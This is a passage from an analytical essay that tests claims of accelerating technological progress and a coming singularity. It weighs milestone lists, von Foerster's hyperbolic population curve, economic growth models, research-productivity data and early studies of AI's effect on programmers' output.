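The choice of endpoints explains most of the rest of the fit. Leaving out the Big Bang, Modis's list runs from ten billion years ago to five years ago, a span of 31 doublings, and has 26 gaps. Each milestone must therefore be about 2.3 times as old as the next on average, whichever events he picks in between. He could have spaced them evenly, with one every 385 million years until the internet, but the list would then have left out the dinosaurs, the apes and all of civilisation before 1995. Compilers want something from every scale of time, and a short list with a similar number of entries from each scale will follow the diagonal.

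The recent end of the chart could help show whether the pattern comes from history or from memory. Suppose the true pattern were a hyperbola ending in 2029, and someone plotted it in 2005 against years before the present. Near the present, the gaps between milestones would level off at about 12 years, half the time then remaining until 2029. If the pattern came purely from memory, the gaps would keep shrinking towards zero. Kurzweil's best-known chart stops about 30 years before his book came out, so it omits the period in which the two patterns would differ most.

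Kevin Drum noticed the missing decades in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He was otherwise persuaded by Kurzweil's case for intelligent machines, but called the chart a cheat. He extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart, and asked why the singularity was not already imminent. Kurzweil rejected the extension in an email, partly because a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't show future dates.

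But Drum had extended the line to the recent past, which the axis allows. A straight line on this chart implies a burst of inventions in the weeks before anyone draws it, whether in 2005 or in 1905. No such burst occurs, so either the line bends near the present or the compiler judges recent events by a different standard. Stopping the chart early avoids this question and leaves out the time elapsed since the last milestone, where a slowdown would first appear.

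### Compilers with no stake, and data without lists

The best reply to the charge of deliberate picking is that people with nothing to gain produced similar lists. Modis is one of Kurzweil's harshest critics, and Boyer expected the next milestone to be human activity devastating species and the environment, followed by the disappearance of humans. Neither was trying to show that a technological singularity was near, so wishful thinking can't be the main source of the pattern. But disinterested compilers still forget or merge old events and learn from similar books, so their agreement rebuts the charge of deliberate picking, the weakest of the four, but does little to weaken the other three.

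Kurzweil's defenders can also point to world population, which doesn't depend on a choice of milestones. The hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026, near the dates from the milestone lists, fit population growth well for much of history. Computing prices don't depend on milestones either, but they cover too short a period to help.

The similarity could arise because every person has the same small chance of starting a major change, which would make the milestone rate proportional to the population. Bellina and colleagues give the population curve as roughly 215 billion people divided by the years left before 2026. Comparing it with Korotayev's curve for Modis's list gives about one milestone for every hundred billion years of human life, in both ancient and modern times. This constant ratio is a stronger argument for the lists than the number of people who compiled them.

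Bellina and colleagues think it is a mistake to equate the pattern in milestones with the pattern in population growth. In their models, population grows through pairs of people, while milestones come from combinations of any number of existing elements. They add that population itself follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the rate does. The second difference does not undermine the argument from population, because a rate proportional to a hyperbola is also a hyperbola.

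The larger difficulty for the population explanation is that the milestone curve continues smoothly through billions of years before there were people. The biological milestones would need another cause, and its effect would have to lead into the human part of the curve without a visible break. Memory and merging apply to both parts in the same way, so they explain the single straight line more simply, even though population growth makes it likely that change in human history did speed up.

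### What older lists could show

The two explanations predict different end dates for lists compiled in other centuries. If the milestones reflect a real hyperbola, a list compiled in 1800 should point to an end date around 2030, as modern lists do. If they reflect memory, the 1800 list should point to a date within a few decades of 1800.

The difference would be measurable. The gap after the Renaissance is 277 years on Korotayev's curve, but about 170 on a memory curve ending in 1800. The contents of the lists would differ too. Modis lists no milestone between 1461 and 1775. A compiler in 1800 who recorded one event per doubling would have listed about three in that period, and later compilers would have dropped them.

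A fair test would need lists from several centuries, all made for some other purpose. It would also need one rule for what counts as an entry, applied by someone who did not know which end date the rule favoured. Early writers believed the world was only a few thousand years old, so the comparison would have to use recorded history alone. Cutting off a modern list at 1800 would not work instead, because its compiler chose the older events from a modern point of view.

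The American historian Henry Adams made one of the early forecasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction in 1904. By 1909 he expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or earlier. He assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it, rather than fitting a curve to a list of milestones. Counting the mechanical phase as the 300 years from 1600 to 1900, he reached a limit in 1921, twelve years after he wrote. Adding another century to that phase moved the limit to about 2025, 116 years after he wrote. A limit in 1921 suits the memory hypothesis and one in 2025 suits a real acceleration, so we can't use his forecast to decide between them.

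## World population and economic output as accelerating curves

World population can be used to test the acceleration without relying on milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They published it in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the date on which the curve became infinite. They took the year from the data and chose the day, von Foerster's birthday, as a joke.

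### The forecast and the count

Their formula gives the number of people N in the calendar year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is practically the hyperbola C/(T − t). Von Foerster and his students gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations estimates, the last of which is a projection reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

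| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | UN (billions) | Formula as a multiple of UN figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.14 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 |

The formula underestimated world population for three decades. Population reached four billion in 1974 and five billion in 1987, according to the intervals between successive billions in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017). These dates are about six and three years earlier than the formula predicted. Also in 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Population reached six billion in 1999, three years later than predicted, and seven billion in 2012, about twelve years later than predicted.

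Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, whose essay appears in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it began falling behind in about 1993. The two accounts hardly differ, because the real population and the formula cross at around that time.

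Growth had weakened long before then. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is very nearly one divided by the number of years left, so it must keep rising. By Nielsen's dates, population grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1959 and 1974, while the formula required 1.5 per cent at the start of that period and 1.9 at the end. Between 1974 and 1987 population grew by 1.7 per cent a year, but the required rate rose from 1.9 to 2.5. Growth therefore fell below the required rate in the 1970s, but population stayed above the level given by the formula for nearly two more decades.

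The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, published when the predicted date passed. Von Foerster's formula required the population to be growing at a rate of about 270 per cent a year by July 2026, compared with 0.83 per cent in the UN projection.

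The economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the forecast in *Science* shortly before the predicted date. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he considers the mathematics sound and thinks the mistake was treating the demographic conditions of the time as permanent. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev agrees that the formula fits the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century.

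The number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Population is still growing because large generations are reaching childbearing age and people are living longer. The 1960 paper proposed halving the birth rate to avoid doomsday, and MacEachern notes that the rate is now slightly less than half what it was then.

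Demographers disagree about when world population will peak and at what level. The UN forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). PLN-Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports on *Terra Incognita*, a 2026 study by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (named in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). The study puts the peak at about nine billion around 2056. It finds a long-term decline in fertility in 219 of 236 countries, with no sign of it ending in any of them. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think world fertility may have dropped below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history.

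### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster thought humans could escape the usual limits on population because they communicate and form coalitions. A larger population would then cope better with its environment instead of competing harder for food. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact account, going back to one million BC, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His basic model has three steps.

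First, each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can then use it at no extra cost. If A is the level of technology, its growth rate is proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Second, people work a fixed amount of land, so output rises with population but less than proportionally:

Y = AN^a, with a between 0 and 1

Third, whenever income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and population grows until income is back where it started. Income per person is Y/N = AN^(a − 1). If it stays constant, the growth rate of population must be 1/(1 − a) times the growth rate of technology. Combining this with the first step gives

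dN/dt = [g/(1 − a)]N²

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth. More people produce more ideas, which feed more people.

The pair-based model of Bellina and colleagues gives the same curve, but it implies that women have more children simply because there are more people in the world, which is doubtful. Kremer's model, in which extra people matter because of what they invent, is easier to believe.

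Kremer also tested the mechanism without fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. The ranking matched this prediction, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out. The comparison has only five cases, and the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, but it is evidence for the mechanism that doesn't come from the population series.

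The third step failed because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so new technology raised incomes instead of population. The model ties growth to the number of people rather than the date. With the 1960 constants, each billion people adds about 0.56 percentage points to annual population growth, so a world of 8.3 billion should be growing by more than four per cent a year, about five times the actual rate.

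If population levels off and each person goes on having ideas at the same rate, technology grows exponentially, so it doesn't become infinite at any particular date. If ideas also get harder to find, technological growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Governments and companies have kept it rising by turning a larger share of people into researchers, but that share can't rise forever.

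### One curve or a few jumps

Economic output should accelerate more sharply than population if people become richer as well as more numerous. Bellina and colleagues fit world output from the year 700 to 2018 with a curve that rises as one over the square of the time remaining. Output on this curve quadruples whenever the time remaining halves, while population doubles.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Earlier researchers had treated deviations from the curve as errors that did not affect later growth. In Roodman's model, a good or bad century changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth.

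Roodman estimated that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. In most of the model's simulations, output eventually becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman interpreted this as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. Growth was faster than the model predicts during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower than it predicts in recent decades.

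Robin Hanson, an economist, had already described the same history without a hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of estimated output with three periods of exponential growth:

| Mode | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In each mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and the doubling time was 100 to 250 times shorter than in the previous one. Hanson cautiously suggested that another mode might appear within a century and double output in a matter of days. That would count as a singularity, but the fit gives no year for it, and two earlier transitions are weak evidence for a third. In his equation, industry approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy, growing at three to four per cent a year, takes about twenty years to double.

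In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, questioned whether the record supports a smooth curve. He argued that estimates for most of the period before 1500 are largely guesswork. There are no censuses from 5000 BC, so historians combine a few archaeological clues with assumptions about how many people a region could feed. World output is even harder to estimate because it also requires guessing incomes. Garfinkel also argued that the reliable part of the record fits a few separate jumps about as well as steady acceleration. The rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution seems too abrupt for the smooth curve, and growth rates had not clearly been rising over the thousands of years before it.

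A later re-analysis, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), supports the jumps. Yakovenko fits population from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that it grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, roughly tripling every three thousand years, then gradually rose above that exponential. Around 1693 the number of people added each year quadrupled, and population began to follow the steep hyperbola that ends close to von Foerster's date only after that.

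Yakovenko attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a different statistical method and also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. The earliest part of Yakovenko's fit is less reliable, because assuming steady growth between two guessed values also produces a smooth exponential.

Nielsen argues instead that a single mechanism produced both the slow growth of antiquity and the "explosion" of modern times. He plots one divided by population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line sloping down to zero, and a straight line has no turning point. This is a useful correction to anyone who infers two mechanisms merely because a hyperbola looks flat and then steep. But whether the line is straight depends on the data. On the same kind of plot, Yakovenko finds a bend around 1700, after which the line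 is about four times as steep. Nielsen's population fit covers only the last two thousand years, and his source, the economist Angus Maddison, gives just a handful of world totals before 1700.

The population record is evidence against part of the complaint about milestones, because it shows that human history did speed up, at least until the 1960s. Population grew by nearly two per cent a year in that decade, vastly faster than any rate sustained in ancient times, and no plausible error in the ancient estimates could remove the difference. The record is much less clear about the shape of the acceleration, which determines the predicted date of a singularity.

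### How far a fitted date can move

Von Foerster and his students were proud of how stable their date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each margin is roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time then remaining, so even by their own account the prediction becomes precise only when the date is close.

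The margins also depend on the same hyperbola holding throughout. Yakovenko's fit to the data before 1700 becomes infinite in the year 3130, so a forecaster in Elizabethan England who relied on it would have put the date about 1,100 years too late. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

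World output gives even less stable dates. In *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006), Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina fitted Maddison's output figures for AD 1 to 1973 and pointed out that von Foerster could have used such data to announce an economic doomsday on 23 July 2005. Nielsen also fits Maddison's output figures, but his constants make output infinite in 1979. Much of the 26-year difference comes from the exponent. Korotayev divides a constant by the square of the time remaining, while Nielsen divides by the time itself, and a curve with a higher exponent needs a later date to fit the same points.

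| Series and period fitted | Source | Fitted date |
|---|---|---|
| Population, AD 1–1958 | Von Foerster | 2026 |
| Population, 10,000 BC–1700 | Yakovenko | 3130 |
| Population, 1700–2000 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| Population, last 2,000 years | Nielsen | 2044 |
| Output, AD 1–1973 | Korotayev | 2005 |
| Output, last 2,000 years | Nielsen | 1979 |
| Output, 10,000 BC–2019 | Roodman | 2047 (median) |

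The same trade-off appears in population. Yakovenko describes a study by Johansen and Sornette that used data up to 2000 and tried three end dates chosen in advance. The best exponent was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Yakovenko thinks all three are close enough to 1, given the scatter in the data, to be consistent with a simple hyperbola. Moving the end date by two decades therefore changed the fit very little.

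Abandoning the hyperbolic curve has not made forecasting much easier. Yakovenko adds a term that makes population peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. His curve closely follows three centuries of data, but its first real forecast may have missed the peak by several decades. The UN projects 8.30 billion people for July 2026, with growth continuing, although its figures run slightly above the World Bank figures he fitted. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a lower figure for that month, 8.2 billion, but expects growth until 2092.

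People also attach different events to these dates. Von Foerster predicted that people would be crushed by overcrowding. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, extrapolates hyperbolic growth in innovation to about 2040 and expects the internet to become a "global brain", but neither event follows from the curve.

### Machines in place of researchers

Kremer's loop broke because extra wealth stopped producing extra people, but AI might restore it. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slowing population growth cancelled the singularity von Foerster had found, and that industrial machinery could not compensate because the process still needed human researchers. If AI can do research, money can buy researchers directly. More ideas then increase output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, without the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up.

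The argument is sound as mathematics if machines can do everything. Let K be the stock of machines, A the level of technology and s the share of output that people reinvest. Output is then AK, and the stock grows by

dK/dt = sAK

Suppose the machines also do the research, and that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, at a rate set by b:

dA/dt = gKA^(1 − b)

Dividing the second equation by the first and solving shows that A eventually grows in proportion to K^(1/(1 + b)). Substituting this into the first equation makes dK/dt proportional to K^(1 + 1/(1 + b)). The exponent is above 1 for any positive b, so growth reaches infinity at a finite date no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

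Automating only research has a much weaker effect on growth than automating production as well. If a fixed number of people still produce all the goods, output is proportional to A, the level of technology. When a constant share of output pays for machine researchers, dA/dt is proportional to A^(2 − b), where b measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. Growth then explodes only if b is below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated b at about 3 for the whole American economy, which implies that the growth rate falls over time. The estimate for computer chips was only about 0.2, so a feedback loop confined to computing could cause explosive growth there but not in the wider economy.

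Most economists who doubt explosive growth mainly dispute the assumption that machines can do everything. Production consists of many tasks, and most of them are hard to do without. If machines became infinitely fast at tasks that now take nine-tenths of all working time, while people did the rest no faster than before, output could rise tenfold at most. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tenth.

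Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in their recent working paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much these "weak links" matter. They use American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth, then model the automation of both production and research. In their model, growth accelerates slowly over the next 75 years. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

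This is a serious objection to near dates, but it rests on the past pace of automation, which believers expect to change. If the human share of the work fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the ceiling in the example would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold, and if no essential human tasks were left, labour would impose no ceiling. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), spending on computing power automates more and more tasks, and growth can reach tens of per cent a year when automation is nearly complete.

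So the disagreement is largely about the last few tasks and how long they take. Some of them may have little to do with intelligence. A drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or relapse, and a power station takes years to build however quickly it is designed. If nobody can shorten these delays, output would not reach infinity at a finite date, though growth could still become very fast by historical standards.

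## Whether progress outside computing has sped up

Kurzweil expected a century of progress, measured at the 2000 rate, to take 25 calendar years, and those years ended in 2026. Nobody can count his paradigm shifts, but his 2001 essay also made some predictions that are easier to check. He treated economic growth as another result of the law of accelerating returns and expected the economy's underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade. He ridiculed pension projections for assuming steady growth of 3.5 per cent a year.

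If US economic growth had started at 3.5 per cent a year in 2000 and doubled every decade, it would have reached 14 per cent in 2020, and the economy would have been about ten times as large in 2025 as in 2000. It was about 1.7 times as large. Kurzweil also reported that labour productivity had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and 2.4 per cent after that, with growth of 5.3 per cent in one quarter of 2000. He thought productivity was reaching the steep part of the curve, but it grew by about 2 per cent a year over the next quarter-century. Kurzweil chose these indicators himself, so the shortfall isn't due to a sceptic's choice of measure.

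### Years of progress since 2000

Besides monetary measures, Cowen (2019) uses life expectancy and crop yields to judge whether science is slowing down. The table adds energy use, travel speed and new drugs, all for the United States. Its last column divides the change since 2000 by the average yearly change in the 1990s, to express it in years of progress at roughly the rate Kurzweil had in mind. By his accounting, progress by the end of 2024 should have equaled 92 such years, or 62 if the rate rose smoothly within each decade.

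| Measure (United States) | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 | Years of progress since 2000, at the 1990s rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity (2000 = 100) | about 30 | 100 | about 120 | 18 |
| Output per head, 2017 dollars | about 8,000 | 50,000 | 69,000 | 15 |
| Life expectancy at birth, years | 47 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 16 |
| Maize yield, bushels per acre | 28 | 137 | 179 | 23 |
| New drugs approved that year | no comparable count | 27 | 50 | 27 |
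| Energy use per head, million BTU | about 125 | 350 | 280 | below zero |
| New York to London | 5–6 days | 7 hours | 7 hours | none |

The recent figures are rounded from government statistics, and those for 1900 are partly historians' reconstructions. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, so its growth is the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines can't explain. Economists often use it to measure a society's overall level of technology, although BloombergQuint's *Maybe This Is as Good as Innovation Gets* (2018) points out that it also reflects taxes and infrastructure.

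None of the measures comes close to 62 years. Drug approvals came closest, with about 830 between 2001 and 2024, against about 310 in the 1990s. Maize yields rose by nearly two bushels a year both before and after 2000. Output and life expectancy grew more slowly than in the 1990s.

The choice of baseline matters because the 1990s were a good decade for American productivity. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about the future of technology depend heavily on the time frame each side prefers. If the baseline were the slow years from 1973 to 1995, the result for total factor productivity would roughly double, to about 36 years. That is more than the number of calendar years that passed, but still far short of the forecast.

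Energy use and travel speed are the weakest tests of whether progress outside computing has sped up. Progress can reduce energy use, as when engines become more efficient. Airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the late 1950s, but believers in accelerating progress can fairly say that they reached the top of their S-curve long ago. Genome sequencing, one of Kurzweil's own examples, is a better case for them. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a faster improvement than in computing. But sequencing, like calculation, is an input, and the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled while sequencing became nearly 200,000 times cheaper.

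Progress looks faster outside the rich countries. World life expectancy rose by about seven years between 2000 and 2024, slightly faster than in the 1990s, largely because poorer countries gained access to treatments and public health measures that already existed elsewhere. Adopting existing technology can also make incomes rise quickly. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, found that between 1950 and 2000 output per head grew about sixfold in China and elevenfold in Japan, although neither country produced many innovations per head. People there lived through a compression of history because their countries adopted technology faster than its inventors had developed it. This compression slows as a country catches up.

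Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021), in *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?*, compared a wide range of indicators of American life and concluded that change around the millennium was not especially rapid by the standards of 1900 to 1950. According to The Good Men Project, the rate of imprisonment was the only one of their indicators that had accelerated rapidly since the 1970s.

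### More researchers for the same progress

Research has received the growing resources that Kurzweil's law relies on. The *Financial Times*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Innovation* (2025), says that research spending and the number of researchers grow every year, but productivity growth in the developed world has trended downwards since the 1960s.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity. They divided the growth rate of something that research improves, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips, by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

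Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41.

The history of chips is a problem for Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = c₂NV, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources N. If N stands for research effort, an 18-fold increase should have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but they kept improving at about the same rate. People did put in more resources, as his law predicts, but they needed the increase just to keep growth exponential.

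Nintil interprets the result as steady progress at a rising cost and mentions a follow-up that extends it beyond the United States. The version in drug research is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Jack Scannell and his colleagues, who named it in 2012, found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. OECD's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* covers Eroom's law alongside computing and farming.

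Bloom and colleagues' finding also depends on their choice of unit, because research productivity declines only when progress is measured as percentage growth. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a large server chip had more than five billion in 2014. Research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold if it is measured by the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip. Percentage growth is a fair measure here because Kurzweil's own forecasts depend on how quickly computing power doubles, but the finding does not mean that researchers have become worse at making things.

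### Counting innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, went further and argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation had been declining for over a century. He took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a single reference book, Bunch and Hellemans's *The History of Science and Technology*. He divided the number of events per year by world population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaks in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

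The decline since 1873 comes from dividing by population. Multiplying his fitted rate by population again gives these totals:

| Year | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 16 | 26 |
| 1980 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 36 |

The total number of events per year kept rising for about a century after Huebner's peak in the rate per head. The total is a better measure of whether history is speeding up, because an invention can change everyone's life however many people there are. But the total rose by only about 40 per cent between 1900 and 2000, whereas under Kurzweil's rule it would have doubled every decade, a thousandfold increase over the century.

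Huebner's list has selection effects of its own, since it comes from a one-volume book with limited space. If the compilers had allotted the same number of events to every year of the twentieth century, the rate per head would still have fallen by nearly three-quarters, because population almost quadrupled. Such a book can also give recent events too much space. This one lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, and Huebner argues that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

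The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's series has a correlation of 0.853 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one book. But Asimov's book had limited space too, so the two books could share a bias.

Wikipedia has no such limit, and it gives a different result. Buera and colleagues used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from its articles, stopping at 1999 so that recent inventions had time to get an entry. They found that innovations per head had risen steadily in the United States for more than two centuries. In Britain the rate had stagnated since the First Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France it fell after the Second World War. These data fit badly with a general limit on technology, since Americans would have faced the same limit. But Wikipedia's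 editors may describe minor modern inventions in more detail than old ones, which would exaggerate the rise. Respectable lists of innovations can therefore support either a rise or a decline.

Huebner also cited the number of patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, which peaked in 1916. According to Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005), John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied that newer data put the rate back at 95 per cent of its peak. By 2019 the rate had passed that peak, with US residents receiving about 510 patents per million people, against roughly 400 in 1916. Huebner's bell curve for patents therefore failed as a forecast, although changes in patent law and company strategy can raise the number of patents without more invention.

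Smart also argued that much innovation goes unseen because it happens inside familiar products. A list may count the car as one innovation, although a Toyota Prius contains very different technology from a Model T. This is a good objection to Huebner's count, and it applies equally to the milestone lists that believers use. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005) summarises Smart's review as conceding that human-initiated innovation may level off as technology satisfies people's needs. That would explain a slowdown rather than refute it.

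### Are new papers less disruptive?

Citations offer a way to look for breakthroughs without a historian's list. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, which sceptics such as Aporia's *The singularity isn't near* cite as evidence of a slowdown. The study asks whether a new paper replaces the work it builds on. If later authors cite the paper without citing its references, it has probably made them less necessary. The score is

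D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that the paper has displaced its predecessors completely, and −1 means that everyone who cites it cites them too. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent.

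In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that much of this decline came from faulty records. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has at least one citation. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes those papers look more disruptive than they were. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains after they allow for these papers. Other critics pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which raises b and c even if science hasn't changed.

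Even with perfect records, the average score would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because Park and his co-authors found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total number grew enormously. If their measure is sound, science produced about as many breakthroughs each year as before, despite a much larger research effort. That would be consistent with steady progress but not with accelerating returns.

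### What output statistics miss

In 2001, before the disappointing statistics came out, Kurzweil argued that official figures miss improvements in quality, since they count a $1,000 computer as $1,000 of output however much better it is than the last one. He cited an estimate by Mark Bils and Pete Klenow that goods had been improving by 1.5 per cent a year, while official statistics allowed for only 0.5 per cent.

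The missing percentage point of growth means Americans are considerably richer than the figures show, but it was also missing in the 1990s. Adding it to growth both before and after 2000 raises the progress in output per head from 15 years' worth to about 18. Progress would reach even 62 years' worth only if statisticians had missed over four more percentage points of growth each year after 2000 than they did in the 1990s.

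Free services such as search engines and online maps could be part of that gap, because people get value from them without paying. The economist Chad Syverson tested this explanation in 2016. He calculated that the American productivity slowdown after 2004 had reduced output by at least $2.7 trillion a year, far more than published estimates of the value of free digital services. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much their economies depended on digital technology. If unmeasured digital goods were hiding the growth, the most digital economies should have shown the biggest slowdowns.

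Syverson's test concerns a slowdown of one or two percentage points, but measurement error would have to be much larger than that to reconcile the data with Kurzweil's forecast. The missing prices of free goods such as online maps also can't explain the physical measures, because life expectancy and maize yields aren't measured in prices.

Defenders can also say that the benefits come late, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors and computers may need as long. A delay would explain why the level of output is low, but not why its growth has not accelerated. If technology's rate of progress doubled every decade and its effects always arrived 25 years later, those effects would also double every decade. A delay can explain the missing acceleration only if it keeps getting longer, and then the acceleration may not reach people's lives at all.

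### What AI has done to output so far

AI could still produce a sudden acceleration. Programming is the best place to look for one, because programmers adopted AI tools early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

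The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing software. Developers who used all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone) produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (sets of changes saved together) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases.

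Demirer and colleagues blame weak links, the stages where people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other at these stages.

The gains were smaller still when measured by how much people used the software. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be.

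Randomised trials have had more mixed results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, and found that an autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A trial in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI on code they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, notes that METR's later estimates are too unreliable to show what the current gains are.

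The 30 per cent gain is unlikely to be the limit. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and later tools tripled that effect in about four years. Better tools may take over reviewing and testing too. But software is the most advanced use of generative AI, so other industries have probably gained less. Even if AI had already raised the whole economy's output by 30 per cent, that would equal about twelve years of growth at the 1990s rate. Output per head would then show 27 years of progress since 2000, still less than half of the 62 that the more lenient version of Kurzweil's forecast required.

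## Artificial intelligence that speeds up its own development

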